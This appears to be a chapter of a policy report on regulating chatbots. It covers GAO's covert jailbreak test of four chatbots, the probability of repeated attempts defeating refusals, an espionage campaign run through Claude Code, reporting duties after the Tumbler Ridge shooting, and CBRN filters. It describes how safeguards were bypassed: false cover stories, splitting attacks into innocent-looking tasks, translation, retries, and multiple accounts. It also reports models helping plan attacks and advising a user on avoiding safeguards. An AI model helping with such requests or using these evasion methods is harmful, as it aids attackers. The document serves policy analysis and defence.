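| New York | None on suicide; a reminder that the chatbot is not human | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | None |
| California | Sexual images, for minors | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer the user; publish the protocol | Extra duties for users the company knows are minors |
| Washington, from 2027 | Sexual content and manipulative techniques, for minors | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user; publish the protocol | Extra duties for minors |
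| Oregon, from 2027 | Sexual content, for minors | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user; report each year | Extra duties for minors |
| Australia | Sexual, suicide and self-harm material, for children | Assess risks and, for riskier services, check ages | Central to the rules |

These laws may not all cover ChatGPT. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which describes ChatGPT fairly well. New York's is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a personal dialogue. OpenAI could argue that a general assistant is not designed for that.

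The reminders are the only common rule that deals directly with long use, and they are weak. A teenager who spent four hours a day with a chatbot might see one or two, and he would already know it was a machine.

Rules that depend on age also require the company to know how old its users are. California's duties apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. Checking everyone's age would solve that problem, but adults would then have to give identity documents or a face scan to a service they may use to discuss their health. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots at all.

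### What a regulator could check from outside

An inspector can read a published protocol in an afternoon. With a test account, they can also check whether a reminder appears after three hours and whether an explicit statement about suicide produces a crisis number. These checks cover most of what New York requires, but they would miss a chatbot whose safeguards work at first and fail in the third month of use.

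Testing for that would take many long conversations. Software could play the user, and OpenAI says it already simulates extended conversations about mental health. A tester would still need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. At 300 replies each, that is 900,000 replies to grade, and testers would have to repeat much of the work when the company changed the model. Graders would also need an agreed standard for unclear cases. A regulator could make the task manageable by testing only for clear failures, such as helping with a plan or telling a child to hide it from their parents, and by concentrating on the riskiest conversations.

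From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but these counts are easy to misread. A higher number could mean that detection has improved, that more users are in distress, or that the chatbot is giving hotline numbers to people who don't need them. By OpenAI's account, Adam's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total.

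A company's records can show whether it knew that a particular user was a child, and what it did after its software flagged him 20 times in a week. A regulator could not learn this from a test account. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over the records, though usually after the harm has happened. Bernard and Hendrix report that in October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can try to prove such a claim false by comparing it with the company's internal tests, without first settling how a chatbot should answer a suicidal user.

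A regulator could get similar evidence earlier if the law let it inspect a random sample of flagged conversations, with names removed, and records of how the company responded to each. Removing names would not fully protect users, because people in distress often describe their families, schools and illnesses in enough detail to identify themselves. The law would also need to strictly limit what inspectors could copy or keep, and users would need to know that inspectors might read their conversations.

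## The US watchdog's covert test of four chatbots

Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help plan a bombing, but four leading chatbots gave investigators for the US Congress that kind of help in 2026. Their safeguards failed to enforce a clear rule. Other cases are less clear, and clinicians can disagree about how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager.

The investigators work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally audits federal agencies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. The GAO released its answer, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), on 18 November.

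### How GAO ran the test

GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four most-used American platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini. Experts helped it choose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the four A to D, so readers cannot tell which chatbot gave which answers.

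In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the companies. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), they used the consumer versions of Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran one test on each platform, and at least one test took more than 300 prompts.

Secrecy made the test more realistic, because no company could prepare for it or treat the investigators differently from other customers. GAO said it got past the safeguards with common techniques, but it left its prompts out of the report so that nobody could copy them. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. Leaving out the prompts was sensible, but it means outsiders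 can't judge how much skill the investigators needed.

### What the chatbots supplied

In under 12 hours, each platform gave the investigators information that GAO judged usable for an attack. GAO cautioned that how long this takes could vary with the topic and the user's experience. All four suggested a method and a place for an attack, and three also suggested a time.

Both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One platform in the grid scenario refused to give certain details but later gave them. Homeland Security Newswire writes that every platform refused at first, but GAO's own summary is less specific: each platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, and the investigators got past these measures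 every time.

Some of the measures came too late to keep the information from the investigators. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had looked at the instructions for an explosive and confirmed that it would detonate. The investigators modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable", meaning that the information could help somebody plan an attack. It did not claim that the attack would succeed, which would also depend on other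 circumstances.

Some maps in the plans were inaccurate, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match a scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two platforms in the explosives scenario were completely "free of hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model makes up. But according to GAO's own table, only those two platforms suggested exact dates, so the wrong date presumably came from one of them. His remark may still be true of the instructions that the bomb squad commander saw.

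### Why a model refuses and then complies

When the model refuses and later complies, only the text it is responding to has changed. Two features of its training explain why that can be enough to change its answer.

The first is that training to help competes with training to refuse. Once a model has learned to predict text, the developer turns it into an assistant by rewarding helpful answers to most requests and refusals of dangerous ones. For a recipe or a tax question, only the training to help matters. For a dangerous request presented as part of a legitimate job, both apply, and the reply depends on which tendency the wording brings out more strongly. An attacker only has to make the request look more like the ones the model learned to help with, even if the tendency to refuse remains.

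FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes OpenAI as telling GAO that its models should refuse "when the available context indicates illicit intent", even if they could give the same information in another context. This is a reasonable rule for dual-use information, but the user supplies most of the context and can lie. Walsh said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". A human expert given only the same text would often be unable to do it either.

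The other feature is that refusals generalise less widely than abilities. A model learns to understand requests from text in many languages, styles and formats, but it learns to refuse from far fewer examples, most of which resemble the requests developers expected. It can therefore understand and answer a request unlike any in its refusal training. This is probably why the translated requests of Yong, Menghini and Bach worked so well on GPT-4.

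Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer could remove some texts from the training data to keep that knowledge out, but much of what an attacker would want to know about chemistry or electrical engineering is also useful to students and engineers, and many chatbots can search the web for what they did not learn. The developer could instead train the model to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, but this would increase over-refusal.

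Whether a chatbot refuses also depends on chance. It usually picks each word partly at random from among the likely ones, so a user who is refused can make the same request in a new conversation and may get an answer.

### What 300 attempts do to a 1% failure rate

Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

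| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Making 300 attempts is not hard, since at one every two and a half minutes it takes about 12 hours. To limit someone this persistent to a 5% chance of succeeding, a developer would need safeguards that fail on no more than about one attempt in 5,850.

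The 1% in this example is close to a figure from the test. OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses and, according to FedScoop, judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the violation rate was about 0.9%.

Walsh described a similar conversation with a company he did not name. Its representatives said that about a third of GAO's more than 300 prompts had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. These figures must be rounded, because they leave no room for harmful answers. Walsh remarked that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got the information they wanted. Both accounts can be true, because a few harmful answers may be enough for an attacker but would barely change the proportions across 300 prompts.

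GAO and the companies also counted different things. OpenAI judged each response against its policies, while GAO judged whether the information as a whole would help an attacker. An answer that breaks no policy, such as one about public transport, can still be part of a plan, so GAO could find a plan dangerous even though OpenAI objected to very few of the responses behind it. A response could also break a policy but be useless to an attacker.

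Real attempts are not independent, so the 95% is only a rough guide. The true chance is often higher. People learn from refusals and change their approach, which makes later attempts more likely to work. Within a single conversation, a partly helpful answer can also make a fuller one more likely. Once somebody has shared a jailbreak that works, the next person may need only one attempt.

The true chance can also be lower. If a model reliably refuses one wording, sending the same message 300 times achieves little more than sending it once. A company may notice a long run of refused requests and suspend the account before the attacker reaches the 300th. The Chinese rules work this way, requiring providers to act against users who keep entering forbidden material. They are less effective against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

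An average of 1% therefore has the same weakness as the Chinese pass mark. If a model always answers the same 1% of forbidden questions, someone who wants one particular answer has a 1% chance of getting it, even after rewording the question 300 times. If the model instead answers every forbidden question for 1% of wordings, someone who tries 300 random wordings has about a 95% chance of getting that answer. The time skilled attackers needed to get past the safeguards would be more informative, which is one reason developers pay specialists to attack them.

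### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting a request's purpose, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). But it and the other companies disputed what GAO's test could prove.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support a comparison of the platforms. GAO tested each platform once and used two different scenarios, so a more detailed plan from platform A than from platform C could reflect a weaker safeguard, an easier subject or chance. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which company got which scenario, but it did not make the scenarios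 equally hard.

To rank the platforms fairly, GAO would have to test each one on both scenarios several times. Ten tests of each combination would make 80 tests. At up to 12 hours each, they would take at most 960 hours, or about six months for one full-time investigator. This seems manageable for a government, although GAO would then have to decide whether to name the platforms. Naming the weakest one would help customers and put pressure on its developer, but it would also help attackers choose a target.

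Four tests were enough for GAO's main finding, because a single success shows that a safeguard can fail. The investigators succeeded in all four, which suggests that the failures weren't flukes. If they had had less than a 47% chance of success on each platform, they would have succeeded on all four less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the four tests were independent and equally difficult, and it applies only to people about as skilled as GAO's investigators.

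The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. GAO pointed to the additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That addresses the claim that ChatGPT did nothing wrong, but it doesn't establish how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. An experienced investigator knows what to ask next and can fill a gap that would stop a beginner. GAO could have settled much of this by marking the source of each part of a plan, even if only Congress and the companies could read that version.

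All four companies also said their products had improved since the tests, and Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. They may well be right, but a company could say the same about almost any such audit. GAO worked on this one from December 2025 to October 2026 and released the results about half a year after the tests, when the companies had newer models. The public was using the older versions when their safeguards failed. To report on current models, a watchdog would have to test them continually and publish within weeks.

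OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It reran the requests behind the 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that it generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. GPT-6 Astra also refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered violations. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) includes a statement to ABC News in which an OpenAI spokesperson again cited improvements in the GPT-6 family.

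The replay is good evidence that these particular requests have become less effective, but weaker evidence that GAO's investigators would now fail. The investigators could choose each message after reading the last reply, and someone attacking GPT-6 Astra could likewise adapt to its refusals, whereas a replay only sends messages written for the old model. The sample is also small. Even if the new model had handled all 325 requests without a failure, and they were a random sample of independent attempts, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.9%. At a rate of 0.9%, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. GAO could test the improvement properly by letting its investigators try again.

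SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected to GAO's use of paid American accounts. It said that its moderation differs by type of account and that these accounts carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. Varying moderation in this way is a poor defence against this kind of misuse, because a person in the United States who is planning an attack there can buy a subscription. Paid American accounts may still be less risky on average, and it is sensible to watch riskier accounts more closely.

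Anthropic also said that it could not verify GAO's findings. Its head of federal affairs asked for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, Scripps News reports. The request is fair, and GAO could give each company the full record of its own chatbot's conversations without publishing anything dangerous.

### Two other tests of chatbots

GAO's investigators worked to get past the safeguards, but other researchers have obtained similar help while openly showing an interest in violence. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ten chatbots that it had run with CNN. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Eight of the chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses.

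The researchers posed as users signalling an interest in violence, in scenarios that included school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. DeepSeek's chatbot ended a conversation about weapons by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Here the context did indicate illicit intent, and the users' supposed age was another reason for caution. The results suggest that many chatbots miss warning signs even when a user does little to hide them. But the campaigners counted responses that assisted the user, a lower standard than GAO's. A chatbot could meet it in most responses without producing anything close to a workable plan.

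Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, tested 15 models, and its attacks succeeded 8% of the time against the most resistant model and 88% against the least. GAO's results could not have revealed a gap like this, because testers who keep trying until they succeed will probably defeat both models. If each attempt on the most resistant model had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 57% of the time. The gap still matters in practice because many people who ask for something harmful give up after a refusal or two, and a model that refuses 92% of attempts will stop far more of them than one that refuses 12%.

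### Whether the chatbots would make an attack easier

Anthropic's most important objection was that GAO had not measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available sources, such as a search engine. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work.

That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary of the report, which says that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed the chatbots but did not time anyone making similar plans without them, so the test did not establish the claim, which may still be correct.

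Chatbots probably provide some uplift over search engines. A search engine returns pages that the user has to sort through, understand and fit together, while a chatbot can select the relevant parts, explain them at the user's level and answer follow-up questions. GAO argues that this helps less skilled people most, by filling gaps in their knowledge.

GAO's results also give reasons to doubt that the uplift was large. The investigators had experience, used outside sources, and knew how to get past safeguards. The plans also contained errors, some of which GAO found by visiting sites and consulting experts. A beginner could not ask a bomb squad commander to check the instructions. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gains less from a chatbot, and may give themselves away or waste time on a plan that does not work.

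An experiment could measure the difference. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers with no relevant training to use either a search engine alone or a search engine and a chatbot. Experts would then grade the resulting plans without knowing which group had produced them. If 30% of people could produce a viable plan in 12 hours with search alone and 60% could with both tools, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. However, the study would teach volunteers to plan attacks. Researchers could substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills, but it would not trigger the safeguards, so they would have to test those separately.

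How much uplift matters also depends on the other defences that could stop an attack. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes an attacker can defeat any one of them. Homeland Security Newswire similarly argues that the test exposed one weak defence and that how much this matters depends on the others, most of which it calls unfinished. The evidence on other layers from GAO's test is not encouraging, since the one account suspension that IBTimes UK describes came after testing had ended. A late suspension could still help prevent an attack if the company also told the police before anyone carried out the plan.

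GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products rather than a federal agency. Hassan wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement and is considering requiring more rigorous safety testing. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI. She says the report shows that the threat is "no longer theoretical". GAO showed that real products can give an attacker usable information, but it did not estimate how likely anyone is to use that information or how much harder the attack would be without a chatbot.

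Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for anyone. A person planning a physical attack still has to obtain materials, handle them and travel, and may make a mistake or attract attention at each step. Attacks on computers do not involve the same delay, because an AI agent with the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself.

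## An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its AI agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Claude Code repeatedly runs programs, examines the results and picks its next step. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

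### What Anthropic reported

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The other attempts may have failed, or Anthropic may have been unable to tell whether they succeeded.

Human operators chose the targets, and Claude Code did most of the remaining work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

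Anthropic attributed 10 to 20% of the work overall to people, an estimate that depends on what counts as work. In one stage that Anthropic described, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, the person accounted for about 4% of the working time, but those few minutes included the decision to go ahead with the break-in. Anthropic also corrected its claim about the model's speed a day after announcing it, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

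The model's mistakes slowed the group down. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

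### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that they had to take most of this on trust. Investigators of an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, as Toby Murray pointed out in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop, made the same criticism and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". A consultant quoted in The Stack considered the report mostly showing off, rating it "90% Flex 10% Value".

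The complaint about evidence is fair, because only Anthropic could read the conversations, and a company that sells a model can benefit from a dramatic story about what it can do. Beaumont's objection about the techniques is weaker, because Anthropic had itself written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Its claim was that the model had coordinated those tools with very little human help.

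Anthropic answered part of the criticism in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from the previous eight months and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. In one case, Microsoft had already publicly described a method the attacker used, so at least part of that account has outside support.

According to Anthropic, the way of working that it had seen in one state-sponsored group in 2025 had since spread to every type of attacker it investigated:

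- A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products recognised the operator's malicious software, AI agents rebuilt it until they no longer did.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents kept searching for unknown software flaws while the members were away.
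- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole access credentials belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.
- One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using access to Claude that he had stolen from its customers.

These cases suggest that a model's mistakes hinder attackers less than they used to, and that an attacker no longer needs a government's resources. They don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases.

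### Ordinary requests with a criminal purpose

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, and the group behind the 2025 campaign got past this training in two ways. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and gave them to Claude without the wider context. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign only after it had gone on for some time.

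The cover story was plausible because companies do pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and these specialists do many of the same things as an intruder. A security firm might ask a model to review a program for flaws, which is lawful if the program's owner has agreed. An intruder who has stolen the program can ask for the same review and get the same answer. The only difference is the owner's permission, which the model cannot see in the code, and a contract pasted in by the user might be forged.

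A list of forbidden outputs, however detailed, has to allow the review for both of these users or forbid it for both. Forbidding it would leave more flaws for intruders to find with other tools.

A pub quiz provides a harmless example of the same problem. Suppose somebody gives a model access to a shared folder and makes four requests over an evening:

1. List the files in the folder.
2. Find the file that changed most recently.
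3. Put the 40 questions in that file into a table.
4. Add the correct answers.

No sensible filter would block any of these requests. The user could be the quizmaster preparing for Friday, or a contestant who found the folder open and is cheating. The requests and answers are identical in both cases, so the company would have to know who the user is to tell the cases apart.

Now suppose the user also asks for help with a team's entry form for the same quiz. This request is ordinary too, but a quizmaster has no reason to enter her own quiz, so anyone who saw all five requests together would suspect that the user was a contestant. A contestant could avoid this suspicion by asking for help with the form from a different account.

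A long sequence of requests can reveal an intruder even when each request is very weak evidence on its own. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an intruder, and each request from a particular account is of a kind that intruders make 1.5 times as often as honest users do. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the user is an intruder by 1.5.

| Requests seen from one account | Factor by which the odds rise | Chance that the user is an intruder |
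|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 30 | About 192,000 | 95% |

Real requests are not independent. An honest professional who makes one request of this kind is likely to make more, so the evidence would build up more slowly than in the table. But the table helps explain why a company may catch an intruder only after a sustained attack. It also shows why intruders split up their work. If the user spread 30 requests evenly over three accounts that the company could not connect, each account would look only 0.6% likely to belong to an intruder.

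In 2026, Anthropic saw an operator linked to Iran use free accounts to build tools for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller sessions.

### Safeguards that look beyond the single request

A company can look for patterns across an account, check who its users are, ban those it catches and warn others about them. Each of these measures also burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

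| Safeguard | Cost in privacy | Delay | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring whole accounts | The company stores and analyses everyone's conversations | Evidence builds up over many requests | Customers who cannot let the company keep their data |
| Verified access | Users reveal their identity, employer and purpose | Users wait for approval | Students, independent researchers and others with nobody to vouch for them |
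| Bans | Investigators read the suspect's conversations | Misuse may continue during the investigation | Honest users whom the company bans by mistake |
| Sharing intelligence | Details of users reach other companies and governments | The company has to check the evidence first | People whom several companies ban because of one company's error |

Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to catch an attack made up of ordinary requests. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised the AI's work, and no longer by their technical skill. A company can see that organisation in an account's records even if every request looks innocent.

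But the company has to keep those records, and some customers use services that promise to retain nothing. A hospital or law firm could have good reasons to want this. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude had used such a service to hide the virologists' requests. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require retaining some data. It is probably right, but retention would also expose the confidential work of honest customers.

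Stolen access causes a different problem for monitoring. The French-speaking activist mixed his requests with those of the customers whose access he had stolen. A company that looked only at the account could blame the victim, and banning the account would cut off both the attacker and the victim's business.

Verified access means giving approved professionals help that other users cannot get. Anthropic now considers this the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities, because a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent. The same argument applies to software flaws. (A blunter measure is to restrict a whole model over cyber misuse, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5.)

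A genuine security professional can have a criminal purpose. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he was also extorting. Either might have passed a check of his professional background. A better check would require the system's owner to confirm that it had ordered the particular test. That would catch more impostors, but it would add paperwork to every test and be hard to apply to free software that volunteers maintain.

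Bans take effect quickly, but deciding when to impose them is difficult. If the company bans the first account it finds, it may protect the next victim but also warn the attackers before it has found their other accounts. Banned users can also return, as the operator of the virologists' platform did within days after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it in May 2026.

A ban also cannot undo work that a user has already finished. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build the state intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on local models and does not need Claude.

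Sharing intelligence can help when a refusal or ban does not stop an operation. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user who asked its model to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with the operation without OpenAI's model. A warning might have helped the prime minister's government prepare.

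### What a company should do with what it finds

A company that monitors its users must sometimes decide whether to report those who seem dangerous. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of one such group. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or build biological weapons, and some had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

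Some of these users may have been students, novelists or people testing the safeguards, and it would be hard to justify sending the police to all of them. But a suspension does little to stop a user who meant to cause harm. The user loses access to one chatbot but keeps any instructions already received, and the suspension alerts nobody who could investigate.

Canada has been debating this choice since 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed eight people, including six children, and then killed herself. Months earlier, an automated review at OpenAI had flagged messages about gun violence in her ChatGPT account. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, decided against it and banned the account in June 2025. She got around the ban with a second account.

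OpenAI's standard for telling the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that her activity did not meet it. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the outcome "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The monitoring did work up to the point where people had to decide. But it is hard to tell from outside whether the employees misapplied the standard or the standard was too strict without knowing how many similar accounts they had reviewed and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

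Ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and threatened to legislate. The company promised a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, and better ways to identify dangerous users. The pressure grew in September, when the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had discussed the effects of an attack with the Tumbler Ridge shooter and advised her on avoiding its safeguards. In response, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for changes to the criminal law that would make AI companies more accountable, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C.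 privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The main argument against a duty to report is that it would turn private conversations into a source of police leads. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that users could face investigations over what they type if the reporting threshold is too low. He adds that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would rather make companies disclose their policies and judge them on whether they follow those policies.

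A chatbot answers messages instead of only carrying them as an email provider does, and its answers may help with an attack. This weakens the comparison with email. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's employees had also already read the messages, so much of the loss of privacy had happened before anyone considered calling the police. A police investigation would still have been a further and more serious intrusion.

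Canada's federal government has proposed Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The first-reading text would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, because the danger need not be imminent. The messages that OpenAI's employees debated would probably have met it.

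The guidelines would tell companies when they "should" notify the police, which is weaker than "must". The bill would also require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what British Columbia wanted. In early December ministers were still giving evidence on the bill to a parliamentary committee, according to Head Topics' *Minister Anandasangaree Warns of Online Radicalization of Canadian Youth*, so it is not yet law.

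The bill states that companies do not have to search their services proactively for harmful content. This protects privacy, but it also lets a company reduce the number of cases it has to consider by monitoring less. Companies that do monitor will probably report too much unless the guidelines are specific, because they may be sued for failing to give a warning, as OpenAI has been, but have less to fear from reporting somebody harmless. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill exposes private chats to police review. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

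The guidelines could limit needless reports by requiring signs of real preparation, such as a named person or place, and a trained person's review of each case before it is reported. They would still be a poor model for some other countries. A duty to tell the local police about a planned shooting is easier to defend than a duty to report any suspected crime, which in Turkey could include insulting the president.

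The bill partly meets Geist's demand for transparency. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they do so. This would let the public debate a company's threshold before a disaster. But a count of notifications would have left out the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI did not notify the police about it before the shooting. Companies should also have to disclose how many cases their staff considered reporting but chose not to report.

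## Filters for weapons questions and the attempts to break them

The GAO investigators and the spies who used Claude Code got past safeguards largely by disguising what they wanted and why. A few questions are so dangerous that a company can reasonably block them no matter who asks. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and a company can vet the few who do. A filter for such questions can rely on the text and mostly ignore the user's explanation. Anthropic has described its filter in unusual detail and has paid people to try to break it.

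### A deliberately narrow target

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections in the company's own policy for increasingly capable models. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The policy calls for safeguards that are robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model.

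The new safeguards were for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, each of which works across nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. It wrote that the measures did not aim to address harms unrelated to CBRN, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or keep people from extracting single facts that are already easy to find.

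According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), someone with a basic scientific education would probably need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months to pursue a weapons project. The answers would have to be reliable as well as detailed, because that person could not check them.

Suppose someone needs 30 forbidden answers for a project, and each attempt to get one has an independent 5% chance of success. They would need about 600 attempts on average, and the filter would block about 570 of them, giving the company many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak, they might need little more than 30 attempts, and the filter might block none.

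The first major drawback of filtering only for CBRN weapons is that it leaves out every other harm. GAO's investigators planned attacks with an explosive device and on the electrical grid. A CBRN filter could work perfectly and still allow conventional plans for both.

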